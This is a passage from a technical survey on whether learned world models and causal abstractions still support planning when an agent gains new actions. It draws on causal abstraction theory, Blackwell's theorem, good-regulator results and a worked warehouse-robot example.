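Of these tests, this one looks the most like a capability gain. However, the full action set $A$ stays the same, and the designers specify each game's possible achievements and their prerequisites by hand. The model reached 87.9% accuracy on later stages of Craftax after training only on earlier ones, but its graph already had places for the later tools. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge the hand-built graph as a limitation. If an agent gained an action its designers didn't foresee, the graph would have no place for it.

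### Later tests on robot tasks

More recent work on simulated robots has mostly found similar results. *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (2025) found that planners often propose action sequences unlike the expert behaviour in the training data, which leads to large prediction errors. To reduce these errors, it corrects the planner's proposed trajectories and retrains the model on them. *AnyGoal* (2026) tested familiar states and actions in combinations rare in expert data. In a task that involved pushing a T-shaped block, the model's predictions changed less when the action changed where the training data was biased, which suggests that the model had learned shortcuts.

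*Skill-JEPA* (2026) restricts the planner instead of correcting the model. The same planner reached more distant goals when it searched over short action sequences learned from data than when it searched over individual actions. Like MuZero's prior, this keeps the search near familiar behaviour, so it doesn't help with an action that isn't in the data.

A plan can fail for reasons other than errors in the learned model. *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (2026) replaced the learned model with the real simulator, which predicts perfectly, and planning still failed when the target was beyond the five steps the planner looked ahead.

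*World-VLA-Loop* (2026), however, reports that a video model of a robot arm correctly followed entirely new action sequences, and attributes this to the broad range of robot data in the model's initial training. It illustrates the result with example videos, which are weaker evidence than errors measured over many trials. The new sequences were also robot arm movements, so the model could draw on similar movements in its training data. A new gripper or tool might have no close equivalent in that data.

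## Causal consistency for some interventions and for all

Experiments on learned models can only cover actions that someone can already perform. Another approach, studied in the field of causal abstraction, is to compare a coarse causal model of a system with a detailed one and work out for which actions the two agree.

### Causal models and interventions

A causal model consists of variables and equations. Each equation gives the value of one variable in terms of the variables it depends on, and factors outside the model supply the rest. An intervention sets some of the variables to chosen values. To work out its effects, a modeller replaces the equations for those variables with these values, keeps the other equations and solves the system again.

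Intervening on a variable is different from observing it. If crates from one conveyor belt usually hold glass, then seeing glass in a crate is evidence that the crate came from that belt. But putting glass into a crate doesn't change which belt the crate came from.

Beckers and Halpern (2018), in *Abstracting Causal Models*, describe an election with 99 voters and a campaign that can air one, both or neither of two advertisements. A detailed model has a variable for every vote. A coarse model keeps only the vote totals of three groups of 33 and the winner. Voters in the same group respond to the advertisements with the same probabilities, so the coarse model seems to lose nothing that matters to the campaign.

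### Exact transformations

In 2017 Rubenstein and others proposed a test for whether a coarse model is faithful to a detailed one. Let $\tau$ be the rule that turns each detailed state into a coarse state, in this case by adding up votes. Let $\omega$ be a rule that translates each intervention on the detailed model into an intervention on the coarse one. The coarse model is an exact transformation of the detailed model if

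$$\tau\left(P_L^{\,i}\right) = P_H^{\,\omega(i)} \quad \text{for every } i \in I.$$

Here $P_L^{\,i}$ gives the probabilities of the detailed states after intervention $i$, and $P_H^{\,\omega(i)}$ gives the probabilities of the coarse states after the translated intervention. The left side comes from intervening in the detailed model and then summarizing the result, and the right side from summarizing first and then intervening in the coarse model. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) call this kind of agreement "causal consistency" in *Causal Abstraction*.

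The set $I$ contains the allowed interventions, which in the election are the choices of advertisements. Beckers and Halpern stress that $I$ must exclude interventions on individual votes, because it is unclear what "make voter 3 vote yes" would mean in a model that has only group totals.

They suggest that the allowed set might consist of the interventions we control, which for a planning agent are the actions in $A$. A coarse model that passes the test for those actions has action-restricted consistency. If the campaign later hires canvassers who can win over one voter at a time, $A^+$ will contain an action with no counterpart in the coarse model.

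Passing the test for a short list of actions is weak evidence that a model is good. Beckers and Halpern show that two unrelated models can each be an exact transformation of the other if the only allowed intervention is to do nothing and only one set of outside conditions has nonzero probability.

A model that lacks a distinction can also pass the test if its probabilities are chosen to fit current conditions. If the delivery robot's merged model gives the right odds that a toss will break glass, it passes the test for tossing until the mix of crates changes.

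### Tau-abstraction and strong tau-abstraction

Beckers and Halpern tightened the definition in several steps. Their $\tau$-abstraction requires the two models to agree under all outside conditions, so the probabilities of those conditions no longer matter. Every coarse state must correspond to at least one detailed state. The modeller also can't choose how interventions are translated, because $\tau$ determines this.

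To translate an intervention, the modeller lists all the detailed states that are compatible with it and applies $\tau$ to each. If the results are exactly the coarse states in which certain variables have certain values, the translation is to set those variables to those values. Otherwise the intervention has no translation. Writing $\omega_\tau$ for this rule, the condition is

$$\tau\left(L(u, i)\right) = H\left(\tau_U(u),\, \omega_\tau(i)\right) \quad \text{for every } u \text{ and every } i \in I,$$

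where $L$ and $H$ give the states of the detailed and coarse models, $u$ stands for the outside conditions, and $\tau_U(u)$ is their coarse version.

Strong $\tau$-abstraction drops the hand-picked list of allowed interventions and requires full interventional consistency. Every intervention that the coarse model can express must have a counterpart in the detailed model, and the two models must agree for every detailed intervention that has a translation. The two notions belong to a larger family, and Lorenz and Tull (2026) report in *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* that researchers have no consensus on which definition suits which situation.

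Some useful models fail the strong test because they can express interventions that nobody could carry out. Beckers and Halpern describe a 100 by 100 grid of black or white pixels and a coarse model with two variables, the number of black pixels in the upper half and the number in the left half. The halves share 2,500 pixels, so making the whole upper half black puts at least 2,500 black pixels in the left half. The coarse model can describe changing one count while leaving the other alone, which isn't always possible. It remains a good model for interventions that set both counts together.

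Even a model that passes the strong test can fail under a new action. The election model appears to pass, since a detailed intervention that fixes all 33 votes in a group can produce any group total. But an intervention on one vote has no translation, so the test doesn't cover it. Full consistency covers only interventions that the coarse model can express, and a new action may not be one of them.

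### Objects with the same energy

Beckers and Halpern's physics example shows how much a coarse model's causal consistency with a detailed one can depend on the list of actions. The detailed model gives an object's mass $m$, speed $v$ and height $h$. The coarse model keeps only the object's kinetic energy $\tfrac{1}{2}mv^2$ and potential energy $gmh$, where $g$ is gravitational acceleration.

One object has mass 2, speed 3 and height 1, and another has mass 1, speed $\sqrt{18}$ (about 4.24) and height 2. Both have a kinetic energy of 9 and a potential energy of 20, so they are in the same state in the coarse model. The table gives the two energies of each object after various actions.

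| Action | Object with mass 2 | Object with mass 1 | Same energies? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 9, 20 | 9, 20 | Yes |
| Set mass to 1, speed to 2 and height to 1 | 2, 10 | 2, 10 | Yes |
| Set mass to 2 | 9, 20 | 18, 40 | No |
| Set speed to 4 | 16, 20 | 8, 20 | No |
| Set height to 3 | 9, 60 | 9, 30 | No |
| Set speed to 0 | 0, 20 | 0, 20 | Yes |
| Double the mass | 18, 40 | 18, 40 | Yes |

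The energy model gives the same prediction for both objects, so it can't be right for both when an action sends them to different energies. Setting the mass to 2 is such an action. Under the translation rule, it counts as doing nothing, because an object of any positive mass can have any pair of energies if its speed and height are right. The energy model therefore predicts no change, which is true only for the first object.

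Beckers and Halpern conclude that the energy model is not a strong $\tau$-abstraction. It is still a sensible $\tau$-abstraction if the only allowed interventions are doing nothing and setting mass, speed and height together. An agent with only these actions can plan with energies if its goals depend only on energies. The model fails when the agent learns to set the mass alone, and it would usually also fail if the agent learned to set only the speed or only the height.

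A brake that stops objects would be harmless, since it removes all the kinetic energy of either object. Doubling the mass is also harmless, although setting it to a fixed value isn't. Doubling doesn't fit the definition of an intervention above, because the result depends on the object's original mass. *Causal Abstraction with Soft Interventions* (Massidda, Geiger and colleagues, 2022) extends $\tau$-abstraction to changes of this kind, which replace a variable's equation with another equation instead of a constant. In one of the paper's examples, the detailed model multiplies two whole numbers and the coarse model records only whether each is even. Doubling the second number always makes it even, so in the coarse model this counts as setting that number to "even".

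So we need to check whether a new action acts the same way on every state the model has merged, not just which variable it changes. The repair in this example is small, because a model that records the mass as well as the two energies can predict every row of the table.

### Total cholesterol

A coarse variable that predicts well from observation can still be a poor basis for choosing actions. Xia and Bareinboim (2024), in *Neural Causal Abstractions*, therefore define agreement between models separately for observations, interventions and counterfactuals. One of their examples is a study of restaurant meals and body mass index that combines carbohydrate, fat and protein into calories. A dish with 90 grams of carbohydrate and a dish with 40 grams of fat both come to 360 calories, but leaving out the fat changes only the second.

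Spirtes and Scheines described a similar problem in medicine in 2004. Total cholesterol includes low-density lipoprotein (LDL), which raises the risk of heart disease in their example, and high-density lipoprotein (HDL), which lowers it. Raising total cholesterol by one unit is therefore an ambiguous manipulation, because its effect depends on which part goes up.

In *What is causal about causal models and representations?*, Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald (2025) give a numerical version of the example, which they chose for simplicity rather than medical realism. LDL and HDL vary independently with equal variance, and the heart disease score is, on average, twice the LDL level minus the HDL level. In observed data, people whose total cholesterol is one unit higher have scores that are half a unit higher on average. A model that treats total cholesterol as the cause predicts the same increase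 for any treatment that raises total cholesterol by one unit.

| Treatment | Change in total cholesterol | Predicted change in score | Real change in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise LDL by 1 | +1 | +0.5 | +2 |
| Raise HDL by 1 | +1 | +0.5 | −1 |
| Raise both by 0.5 | +1 | +0.5 | +0.5 |

The model is exactly right if every available treatment changes LDL and HDL by the same amount. It is wrong once a drug acts on only one of them, and if that drug acts on HDL, the model gets even the direction of the effect wrong. Jørgensen and colleagues find treatments that also contradict the reversed model, in which heart disease causes cholesterol.

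Splitting total cholesterol into LDL and HDL still leaves some ambiguity. The drug torcetrapib, for example, raises HDL by blocking a protein that moves cholesterol out of HDL particles. *Effects of Torcetrapib in Patients at High Risk for Coronary Events* (Barter and colleagues, 2007) reports a trial of the drug in 15,067 high-risk patients. After a year, patients on the drug had 72% more HDL cholesterol and 25% less LDL cholesterol than at the start. Although both changes should have protected them, their rate of cardiovascular events was 25% higher than in the comparison group and their death rate was 58% higher. The manufacturer stopped the trial early.

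The drug also raised blood pressure and the level of aldosterone, a hormone that makes the body retain salt. If these off-target effects caused the harm, the trial is poor evidence about what higher HDL does, because torcetrapib did not act on cholesterol alone. Alternatively, raising HDL in this way may be useless or harmful, in which case the model behind the drug was wrong. Barter and colleagues found evidence of off-target effects but could not rule out this second explanation.

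In a 2017 trial of about 30,000 patients, those given anacetrapib, which blocks the same protein, had 9% fewer major coronary events. This makes it less likely that blocking the protein is itself harmful, but it doesn't establish that higher HDL is beneficial, because anacetrapib also lowers LDL.

### Which actions count as interventions

The dispute over torcetrapib illustrates a general objection by Jørgensen and colleagues. Interventions are operations on a mathematical model, and the usual theory has no rule for deciding which action in the world carries out which intervention. Treating an agent's action set as a set of allowed interventions assumes such a rule.

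Jørgensen and colleagues illustrate the problem with a dialogue. Sofia believes that $A$ causes $B$, so she predicts that setting $B$ to 5 will leave $A$ unchanged. Omar tries it and finds that $B$ is 5 but $A$ has moved to 1. Sofia replies that he must have intervened on $A$ too, and she accepts an attempt only when it gives the result she predicted. If only actions that confirm a model count as interventions, no experiment can refute it. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that, under this rule, every model that fits the observed data is also valid for interventions.

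This circularity is hard to avoid. Jørgensen and colleagues list four reasonable conditions for matching actions with interventions:

- If an action has the same results as one of the model's interventions, it counts as that intervention.
- An action can't count as two interventions with different predicted results.
- Whether an action counts as an intervention doesn't depend on which other interventions the modeller considers.
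- An action that creates dependencies between variables that the model rules out doesn't count as an intervention.

They prove that any rule that meets all four conditions is circular for every action that makes a difference to the observed variables. A modeller who wants a testable model has to give up at least one condition. For example, the modeller could count any action that sets total cholesterol to the right level as an intervention on total cholesterol, whatever else it changes. That rule violates the second condition, but it allows the effects of a drug that raises only LDL to refute the total cholesterol model. The rule is also so strict that, with a large action set, it may leave no valid model for variables that seem sensible.

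Another option is to count only the simplest action that achieves a given change. In a study of the effects of smoking, participants who take up smoking and also start exercising would not count, because smoking alone is simpler. But people can disagree about what is simple. Jørgensen and colleagues imagine a person who can move to any of six positions, three on the left and three on the right. Two of the left positions earn 1 and the other earns −1, so a coarse model predicts that going left has a two-thirds chance of earning 1. This prediction is correct if the simplest way to go left is to pick a left position at random. It is wrong if the simplest way is to take the fewest steps, because the person then reaches the position that earns −1.

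The same example applies to an agent that gains a capability. The agent can rely on the coarse model while it can only wander left or right, but not once it learns to choose its exact position.

Jørgensen and colleagues also argue that causal abstraction only moves the problem down a level. Deciding whether an action counts as a coarse intervention means identifying which detailed intervention it carries out, but that may require a still more detailed model, and so on without end. They accept that the regress stops in artificial neural networks, where it is clear what it means to set the activation of a neuron. Geiger and colleagues make a similar point in favour of studying such networks, which is that researchers can measure and manipulate their smallest variables with perfect precision. The same should be true of a game or simulator whose program defines every variable, but it isn't true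 of a warehouse or a patient.

A $\tau$-abstraction doesn't always preserve a model's validity. Jørgensen and colleagues' counterexample amounts to a dial with four positions and a coarse model that describes the position with two independent binary digits. Turning the dial to its first position sets both digits to 0. If this counts as an intervention on the second digit, the coarse model wrongly predicts that the first digit is still equally likely to be 0 or 1. In another example, replacing two causes with their sum turns an invalid model into a valid one, even though the result isn't a $\tau$-abstraction.

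A planning agent can avoid part of the objection, because its model can take a command such as "toss" directly as an input. Nobody has to decide which variables a toss intervenes on, and the agent can check the model's prediction by tossing something. Jørgensen and colleagues' own framework starts the same way, with a list of actions and the results of each.

But this reply works only for commands that the agent has already tried. To predict its first toss from its experience of pushing, the agent must describe the toss using variables it already knows, perhaps as a change in the crate's position. It must then assume that the toss changes nothing else directly, but a toss also makes the crate land hard. The objection is therefore most serious for new actions.

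### How consistency differs from value equivalence

Causal consistency requires a model to give the right states, at its own level of detail, whereas value equivalence requires only the right values. The motionless model of the shuttle described earlier gives the right value for each stop but is wrong about where the shuttle goes, so it is value equivalent but not causally consistent.

A model can also be consistent without being value equivalent. Suppose that leaving an object alone earns 1 if its speed is below 4 and 0 otherwise. The object with speed 3 earns 1 and the object with speed 4.24 earns 0, but the energy model doesn't distinguish them, even though it predicts energy as accurately as before. Jørgensen and colleagues point out that, in the extreme case, a model whose only variable always equals zero is valid for every intervention it can express. A consistent model is useful only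 if its coarse variables also include whatever the rewards depend on.

Bisimulation, the test described earlier for merging states, combines both requirements. Each group of merged states is a coarse state, and the agent's actions are the allowed interventions.

If the reward changes, a consistent model still works as long as the new reward depends only on its coarse variables, whereas a value-equivalent model may have to be fitted again. But consistency is easier to break than value equivalence. Suppose that a toss earned the delivery robot 12 even when it broke the glass. A model that merged the two kinds of crate would then give the right value for every toss. If the model also had to predict whether each delivery arrived intact, the merger would make it inconsistent, but this would affect the robot's reward only if its owner began to charge for breakages.

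## How much a model must contain to serve every future decision

Value equivalence and causal consistency both depend on a list of policies, actions or interventions. A designer who doesn't know which actions an agent will gain might instead try to build a model that can serve any decision. Several theorems connect success over a wide range of decisions with the information an agent must have, but only some cover actions that the agent doesn't have yet.

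### Comparing sources of information

In the early 1950s the statistician David Blackwell worked out when one source of information is at least as useful as another for every possible decision. Suppose the delivery robot can't see inside its crates, half of which hold glass, and an engineer can fit it with one of three sensors. Each sensor either gives a signal or doesn't.

The robot faces two separate decisions. In one, it guesses a crate's contents and earns 1 if it is right. In the other, it either keeps the crate and earns nothing, or sends it to a glass counter and earns 1 if the crate holds glass and −20 if it is empty.

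| Sensor | Signals for empty crates | Signals for crates of glass | Average reward for guessing | Average reward at the glass counter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New scale | 10% | 90% | 0.9 | 0 |
| Old scale | 20% | 80% | 0.8 | 0 |
| Rattle detector | 0% | 50% | 0.75 | 0.25 |

The old scale is a "garbled" version of the new one, because reversing one in eight of the new scale's readings at random gives exactly the old scale's error rates. In general, let $P(x \mid s)$ be the probability that a source gives reading $x$ in state $s$, and let $Q(y \mid s)$ be the same for another source. $Q$ is a garbling of $P$ if there are probabilities $G(y \mid x)$, which don't depend on the state, such that

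$$Q(y \mid s) = \sum_x G(y \mid x)\, P(x \mid s) \quad \text{for every } s \text{ and } y.$$

Blackwell proved that $P$ is at least as good as $Q$ for every decision exactly when $Q$ is a garbling of $P$. "Every decision" means every set of actions, every reward function and all initial probabilities of the states. The old scale is a garbling of the new one, so the new scale never does worse. Neither the new scale nor the rattle detector is a garbling of the other, so which is better depends on the decision.

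An agent with the better source can do at least as well as one with the worse source, because it can garble its own readings and then act as the other agent would. For the converse, suppose that $Q$ is not a garbling of $P$. The garblings of $P$ form a convex set, so some weighted sum of probabilities is higher for $Q$ than for anything in the set. Using the weights as rewards gives a new decision problem, with one action for each reading of $Q$, in which an agent with $Q$ gets a higher expected reward than any agent with $P$. The proof constructs these actions, and the agent need not have any of them at present.

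A state abstraction is also a garbling, because the agent can compute the coarse state from the detailed one. Suppose the agent could tell two equally likely states apart, but its model merges them. It then gains an optional action with a reward of 1 in one state and −1 in the other. With the detailed model, it could average 0.5 by using the action only in the first state, but with the merged model it could average only 0. An abstraction that serves every decision therefore can't merge any states that the agent could otherwise tell apart.

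Blackwell's theorem covers future actions, but it takes the list of states as given. It also assumes that the agent knows what each action earns in each state by the time it decides. A robot that knows which crates hold glass may still not know that tossing a crate breaks the glass. Keeping every distinction between states lets the robot learn the right rule for tossing, but the robot still has to learn it.

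### The good regulator theorem

Conant and Ashby made a more ambitious claim in the title of their 1970 paper, *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*. In their setting, a regulator sees the state $S$ of a system and chooses a response $R$, and $S$ and $R$ together determine an outcome $Z$. A good regulator makes the outcome as predictable as possible, by minimizing the entropy of $Z$, and doesn't randomize unnecessarily.

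Conant and Ashby's 1970 paper "Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System" proves that the response of the simplest regulator that minimizes the entropy of outcomes is a deterministic function of the system's state. Suppose that in some state a regulator randomizes between two responses that lead to different outcomes. Always choosing the response whose outcome has the higher overall probability would lower the entropy, so the regulator had not minimized it. If both responses lead to the same outcome, the randomness is unnecessary, so the simplest regulator has none.

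The title implies more than this. A robot that pushes every crate, whatever is inside, always produces the same outcome, "delivered intact". Its response is a constant function of the crate's contents, so it carries no information about them. A robot that crushed every crate would also be a good regulator by this definition, since its outcomes would be just as predictable. The proof also assumes that the regulator observes the system's state directly and doesn't have to infer it.

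The theorem is of little use for new actions. If the robot learns to toss, always pushing still gives the lowest possible entropy, so the same regulator with the same empty "model" still satisfies the theorem.

### Summaries for a task revealed later

John Wentworth, a researcher who works on the theory of agents, proposed a repair in 2021. His regulator first receives data $X$ about the system and stores a summary $M$. It then receives a task $Y$ and must choose a response using only $M$ and $Y$. Because it stores $M$ before receiving $Y$, $M$ must contain whatever any possible task might require.

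Wentworth assumes that the tasks are varied enough. Whenever two values of the data give different probabilities for the system's state, the best response must differ for at least one task. He then proves that the smallest summary that always permits the best response keeps exactly those probabilities:

$$M(x_1) = M(x_2) \quad \text{exactly when} \quad P(S \mid x_1) = P(S \mid x_2).$$

If two values of $X$ give the same probabilities, the best response is the same for every task, and the smallest summary doesn't distinguish them. If they give different probabilities, some task requires different responses, so the summary must distinguish them. For simplicity, the argument assumes a single best strategy.

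The condition on the tasks does most of the work. Suppose the delivery robot reads a crate's label, which gives the probability $g$ that the crate holds glass, and later learns whether it may toss the crate. At the usual rewards, tossing beats pushing when $g$ is below 6.25%, so one bit of memory is enough. Now suppose that the reward for tossing an empty crate is an amount $w$ above 10, which the robot also learns later. Tossing is then better when

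$$g < \frac{w - 10}{w + 20}.$$

As $w$ increases from 10, this threshold takes every value between 0 and 1, so the robot has to store the exact probability. For one new action, the robot needs to store only one bit if the rewards are fixed, but all of $P(S \mid X)$ if they are unpredictable.

This repair covers future actions if some values of $Y$ indicate that the agent has gained them. Like Blackwell's theorem, it assumes that the agent will then know how each action's outcome depends on the state. It also concerns the best possible regulator with the smallest summary, and learned models seldom perform optimally or use the smallest summary.

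### Agents that adapt to many shifts

The theorems so far concern the information an agent keeps for a decision. In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) ask what an observer could work out from an agent's behaviour. Their agent makes one decision to maximize a known reward function, which depends on the decision and on variables in the environment. The agent must also cope with shifts, outside interventions that change some of those variables. It is told which shift has occurred but can't practise under the new conditions.

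Richens and Everitt's main theorem assumes that the agent makes the best decision under every "local" shift, which changes a variable without reference to the others, and under every random mixture of such shifts. For almost all environments, an observer could then use the agent's decisions to reconstruct the full causal model of the variables that affect its reward, including variables the agent can't see. If the agent falls slightly short of the best decision, the reconstruction has errors proportional to the shortfall.

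The proof depends on finding the points at which the agent changes its mind. Suppose the delivery robot can push or toss but can't see a crate's contents, and an observer wants to know what share $g$ of one supplier's crates hold glass. The observer tells the robot that with probability $q$ the crate comes from that supplier, and that otherwise someone has filled it with glass. The robot should toss when the overall probability of an empty crate reaches 93.75%, so it switches from pushing to tossing when

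$$q\,(1 - g) = 0.9375.$$

If the robot switches at $q = 0.957$, then $g$ is about 2%. If the supplier's crates held too much glass for tossing ever to be the better choice, the observer could mix in crates that someone has emptied instead. The observer can repeat this for another supplier, and a different value of $g$ would mean that the choice of supplier affects the contents. In larger environments, the proof works backwards from the variables that directly affect the reward to their causes.

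The theorem excludes shifts that change the agent's available decisions, its reward function or the list of variables, so it doesn't cover gaining an action. It also excludes tasks in which one decision is best under all conditions, such as the task of a robot that can only push. That robot could therefore adapt perfectly to every change in the warehouse without knowing anything about glass.

But a causal model can help with one type of new action: those that amount to interventions on variables the model already contains. If the robot already adapts whenever the warehouse changes supplier, its policy contains the information needed to predict what would happen if the robot could choose the supplier. Somebody still has to decide which intervention a new action carries out, which is the difficulty Jørgensen and colleagues raised.

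The set of shifts in the theorem is very large, since it includes local interventions on every variable in the environment. Richens and Everitt expect an agent that is robust to fewer shifts to have a less complete causal model. The proof also assumes that the decision doesn't change the environment variables that affect the reward. This assumption rules out most control tasks, but Richens and Everitt think the result will extend to them, because the assumption mainly simplifies the proof.

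### Agents that reach many goals

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) covers agents whose actions change the environment. The agent sees the whole state and has to reach goals, which can be sequences of subgoals such as "go to the kitchen, then switch on the dishwasher". A goal's depth is the number of subgoals in its longest sequence. For every goal of depth at most $n$, the agent's chance of success must be at least $1 - \delta$ times the best possible chance.

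Richens and colleagues prove that such an agent's policy determines an estimate $\hat P$ of every transition probability $P$, with an error of at most

$$\left| \hat P - P \right| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

To obtain the estimate, an observer gives the agent a goal that it can meet in either of two ways. Suppose a robot's attempts to lift a crate succeed with probability 0.7. The observer asks it to try 100 times and succeed either at most $k$ times or more than $k$ times. The robot must indicate with its first action which outcome it is pursuing. A perfect agent switches from "more than $k$" to "at most $k$" when $k$ reaches about 70, so dividing the switching point by 100 gives the probability. This goal has a depth of 201, and the error is at most 0.05 for $\delta = 0.1$ and 0.14 for $\delta = 0.9$. Even an agent with a tenth of the best possible success rate must therefore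 have a fairly accurate model, if it keeps up that rate on such long goals.

The agent doesn't have to be competent at every goal, because the proof needs only a small set of goals for each transition probability. But Richens and colleagues prove that an agent that cares only about the result of its next action can behave perfectly without its policy revealing anything about the transition probabilities.

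In an experiment with 20 states and five actions, Richens and colleagues recovered accurate models on average, even from agents that failed completely at some goals. They trained those agents on data from random behaviour, so the data covered all five actions.

The definitions and the proof indicate that this theorem doesn't cover actions the agent has not gained yet. The transition probabilities are those of the actions in $A$. To estimate one, the observer sets a goal that requires the agent to take that action repeatedly, which is impossible if the agent lacks the action. The proof does temporarily add an imaginary action to the agent's set, one that returns the agent to a chosen state with certainty, but only to make the best chance of success easier to calculate. It then shows that the agent can do equally well without this action.

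A sixth action in the 20-state environment would introduce up to $20 \times 19 = 380$ new probabilities, and the agent's earlier competence implies nothing about them. Richens and colleagues suggest, among other uses, extracting models from capable agents to check whether plans are safe, but a model extracted before the action was added could not check a plan that used it.

The theorem does weaken one premise of the argument about new actions, that the model may lack the distinctions the new action requires. A robot that must satisfy any request, including "bring me a crate of glass", can't treat the two kinds of crate as the same, as the pushing robot could. An agent trained for many goals may therefore already make the distinction that tossing requires, and need only learn the effects of tossing.

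This depends on the theorem's assumption that every state can be reached from every other by some sequence of existing actions. A model of a robot that can only push therefore can't include broken glass, because pushing never causes it. The model still couldn't include broken glass after the robot learned to toss, because the robot can't mend it. The theorem doesn't cover new actions that cause irreversible changes.

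Richens and colleagues point out that even knowing every transition probability for the old actions generally doesn't determine whether one variable causes another within the same time step. Suppose a warning light comes on whenever the warehouse floor is wet. The robot can predict both perfectly without knowing whether switching off the light would dry the floor. It needs to know this once it has an arm that can reach the switch. Adapting to changes in the environment therefore requires more knowledge than reaching new goals in the same environment, and some of that extra knowledge is useful for new actions.

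The proof assumes that the agent sees the whole state, though *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that don't. Richens and colleagues caution that the agent need not use the model to plan. They showed that the policy contains the information, in the sense that an observer can calculate the probabilities from it.

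### Models attributed by an observer

This is a broad use of the term, and *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) calls the meaning of "world model" still surprisingly ambiguous. *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) uses a weaker notion that applies to many more systems, defining a model as a set of beliefs that an observer can consistently attribute to an agent.

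Virgo and colleagues consider a deterministic agent with internal states $x$, connected to an environment with states $y$. An observer chooses a "good set" of combinations of the two, such as those in which a room is between 19 °C and 25 °C. The agent is a good regulator if there is a non-empty set $R$ of good combinations that the whole system never leaves once it is inside. They prove that an observer can interpret such an agent as having beliefs about its environment and updating them in response to its sensors.

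A natural way to construct such beliefs is to have an agent in state $x$ consider possible every environment state $y$ for which $(x, y)$ is in $R$. If the environment is in one of those states, the next pair of agent and environment states is also in $R$, so the agent will then consider the environment's new state possible.

The observer can attribute a trivial belief to the pushing robot, such as that any crate might hold anything, which is true and never needs updating. Virgo and colleagues accept this because it explains how simple machines can regulate things without any apparent model. An attributed model therefore doesn't have to help with a new action. Once the robot starts tossing, the combined system behaves differently, and the observer has to find a new set $R$, if there is one.

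### Why no bounded model serves every action

Blackwell's theorem and Wentworth's repair both imply that an agent preparing for every possible action must keep all its information about the state. Value equivalence has the same consequence, since only the true model passes a test with every policy and every function. But agents have limited memory and computing time, so they must leave something out.

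Suppose each crate has ten yes-or-no properties, which makes 1,024 possible kinds of crate. A robot with nine bits of memory per crate can distinguish at most 512 groups, so it must merge some kinds. For any two kinds it merges, some possible action earns 12 with one and −20 with the other. Whatever the robot chooses to store, there will therefore be possible actions for which it can't tell from memory whether a crate is the kind that earns 12 or the kind that loses 20.

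The robot could preserve everything it can see by storing a full camera image of every crate, but to plan several steps ahead, it also has to predict how these details change. A general table of transitions between 1,024 kinds of crate has $1{,}024 \times 1{,}023$, or about a million, free probabilities for each action. An agent with limited resources may therefore be able to store facts that it can't include in its planning model.

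The robot will never gain most conceivable actions, such as one that works only if a crate has an odd number of scratches. A designer can therefore require the model to contain less by specifying a family of actions the robot might plausibly gain. How much the model must contain then depends on that family.

### What a restricted family of actions requires

Of the kinds of new action, skills made of old actions require the least from a model in principle, because a correct one-step model of the old actions is enough. By Richens and colleagues' theorem, an agent that is competent at enough long goals already has an approximate version of that model. Small errors can still add up over a long skill, and the model may lack rare transitions altogether.

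Small variations on old actions may not require any new distinctions either. Under Chandak and colleagues' assumption that nearby actions have similar effects, suppose that the model has merged states $s_1$ and $s_2$ because an old action $e$ gives both the same chance of leading to each group of states. For a new action $e'$, let $P_g(\cdot \mid s, e')$ be the probabilities of the next group. By the triangle inequality,

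$$\left\lVert P_g(\cdot \mid s_1, e') - P_g(\cdot \mid s_2, e') \right\rVert_1 \le 2\rho \left\lVert e' - e \right\rVert.$$

If $e'$ is close to $e$, the merged states still behave almost alike, so the old grouping still approximates transitions well. Predicting rewards would require a similar assumption about rewards. A slightly harder push might belong to this family, but tossing affects glass so differently from pushing that the bound would be too large to guarantee anything.

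For actions that set variables the agent already knows about, the model has to get the causal relations between those variables right. Predicting the results of the old actions isn't enough, as the warning light example shows.

The designer may instead have a list of specific actions to prepare for. The model should then separate two states if any action on the list would have different results in them. Suppose the robot can only push, and engineers plan to add three actions, each of which ends the delivery and either succeeds or fails depending on the crate. Three actions with two results each give at most $2^3 = 8$ groups of crates, so three bits per crate are enough, however many properties crates have. Longer tasks may require more groups, because states that lead to separated states may need to be separated too. The engineers also need to know which properties decide whether each action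 succeeds before the robot has tried it.

If even this is too much to store, the designer has to decide which actions matter most. Let $\pi_i$ be the probability that the agent gains action $i$, and let $L_i(\phi)$ be the reward it would then lose by using abstraction $\phi$ instead of the full description. A reasonable choice is the abstraction that fits in memory and has the smallest expected loss

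$$\sum_i \pi_i\, L_i(\phi).$$

Suppose the robot can record either a crate's contents or its weight. It has a 30% chance of learning to toss crates, and if half of them hold glass, it would then lose 1 per crate by not knowing the contents. It also has a 60% chance of learning to stack crates, and it would then lose 0.2 per crate by not knowing the weight. The expected loss per crate is 0.3 if it leaves out the contents and 0.12 if it leaves out the weight, so it should record the contents even though it is more likely to learn stacking. If the chance of learning to toss were only 10%, the robot should record the weight instead, although it would not know the contents if it did learn to toss.

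## Broad self-supervised models compared with decision-focused models

A designer who can't list the actions an agent might gain can train a broad world model instead of a decision-focused one. The designer trains it to predict observations in general, hoping it will keep facts that matter for the new actions. Researchers call this training self-supervised because the targets come from the recorded observations, not from rewards or human labels.

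### Three self-supervised losses

In *Procedural Generalization by Planning with Self-Supervised World Models*, Anand, Walker and colleagues (2021) added three self-supervised losses to MuZero, one at a time. The model encodes the recent past and predicts several steps ahead using the actions the agent took, and each loss compares the prediction with what the agent then observed.

The reconstruction loss turns the predicted internal state back into an image and measures the error in every pixel. If the loss only averages these errors, the model can ignore small objects. Suppose that the only sign of glass in a 96 by 96 camera image is a glint that covers four pixels. On a scale where a completely wrong pixel counts as 1, missing the glint adds at most 0.0004 to the average. Anand and colleagues therefore add the largest single error:

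$$L = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (x_i - \hat x_i)^2 + \max_i\, (x_i - \hat x_i)^2$$

Here $x_i$ are the real colour values in the image and $\hat x_i$ are the predicted ones. Missing the glint can now add as much as 1.

The contrastive loss sets the model a recognition task. The model predicts a short vector $x$ for the later observation and has to pick out the real one, with vector $y$, from a set of candidates $y_j$. Leaving out a regularization term, the loss has the form

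$$L = -\log \frac{\exp\left(\cos(x, y)/\tau\right)}{\sum_j \exp\left(\cos(x, y_j)/\tau\right)},$$

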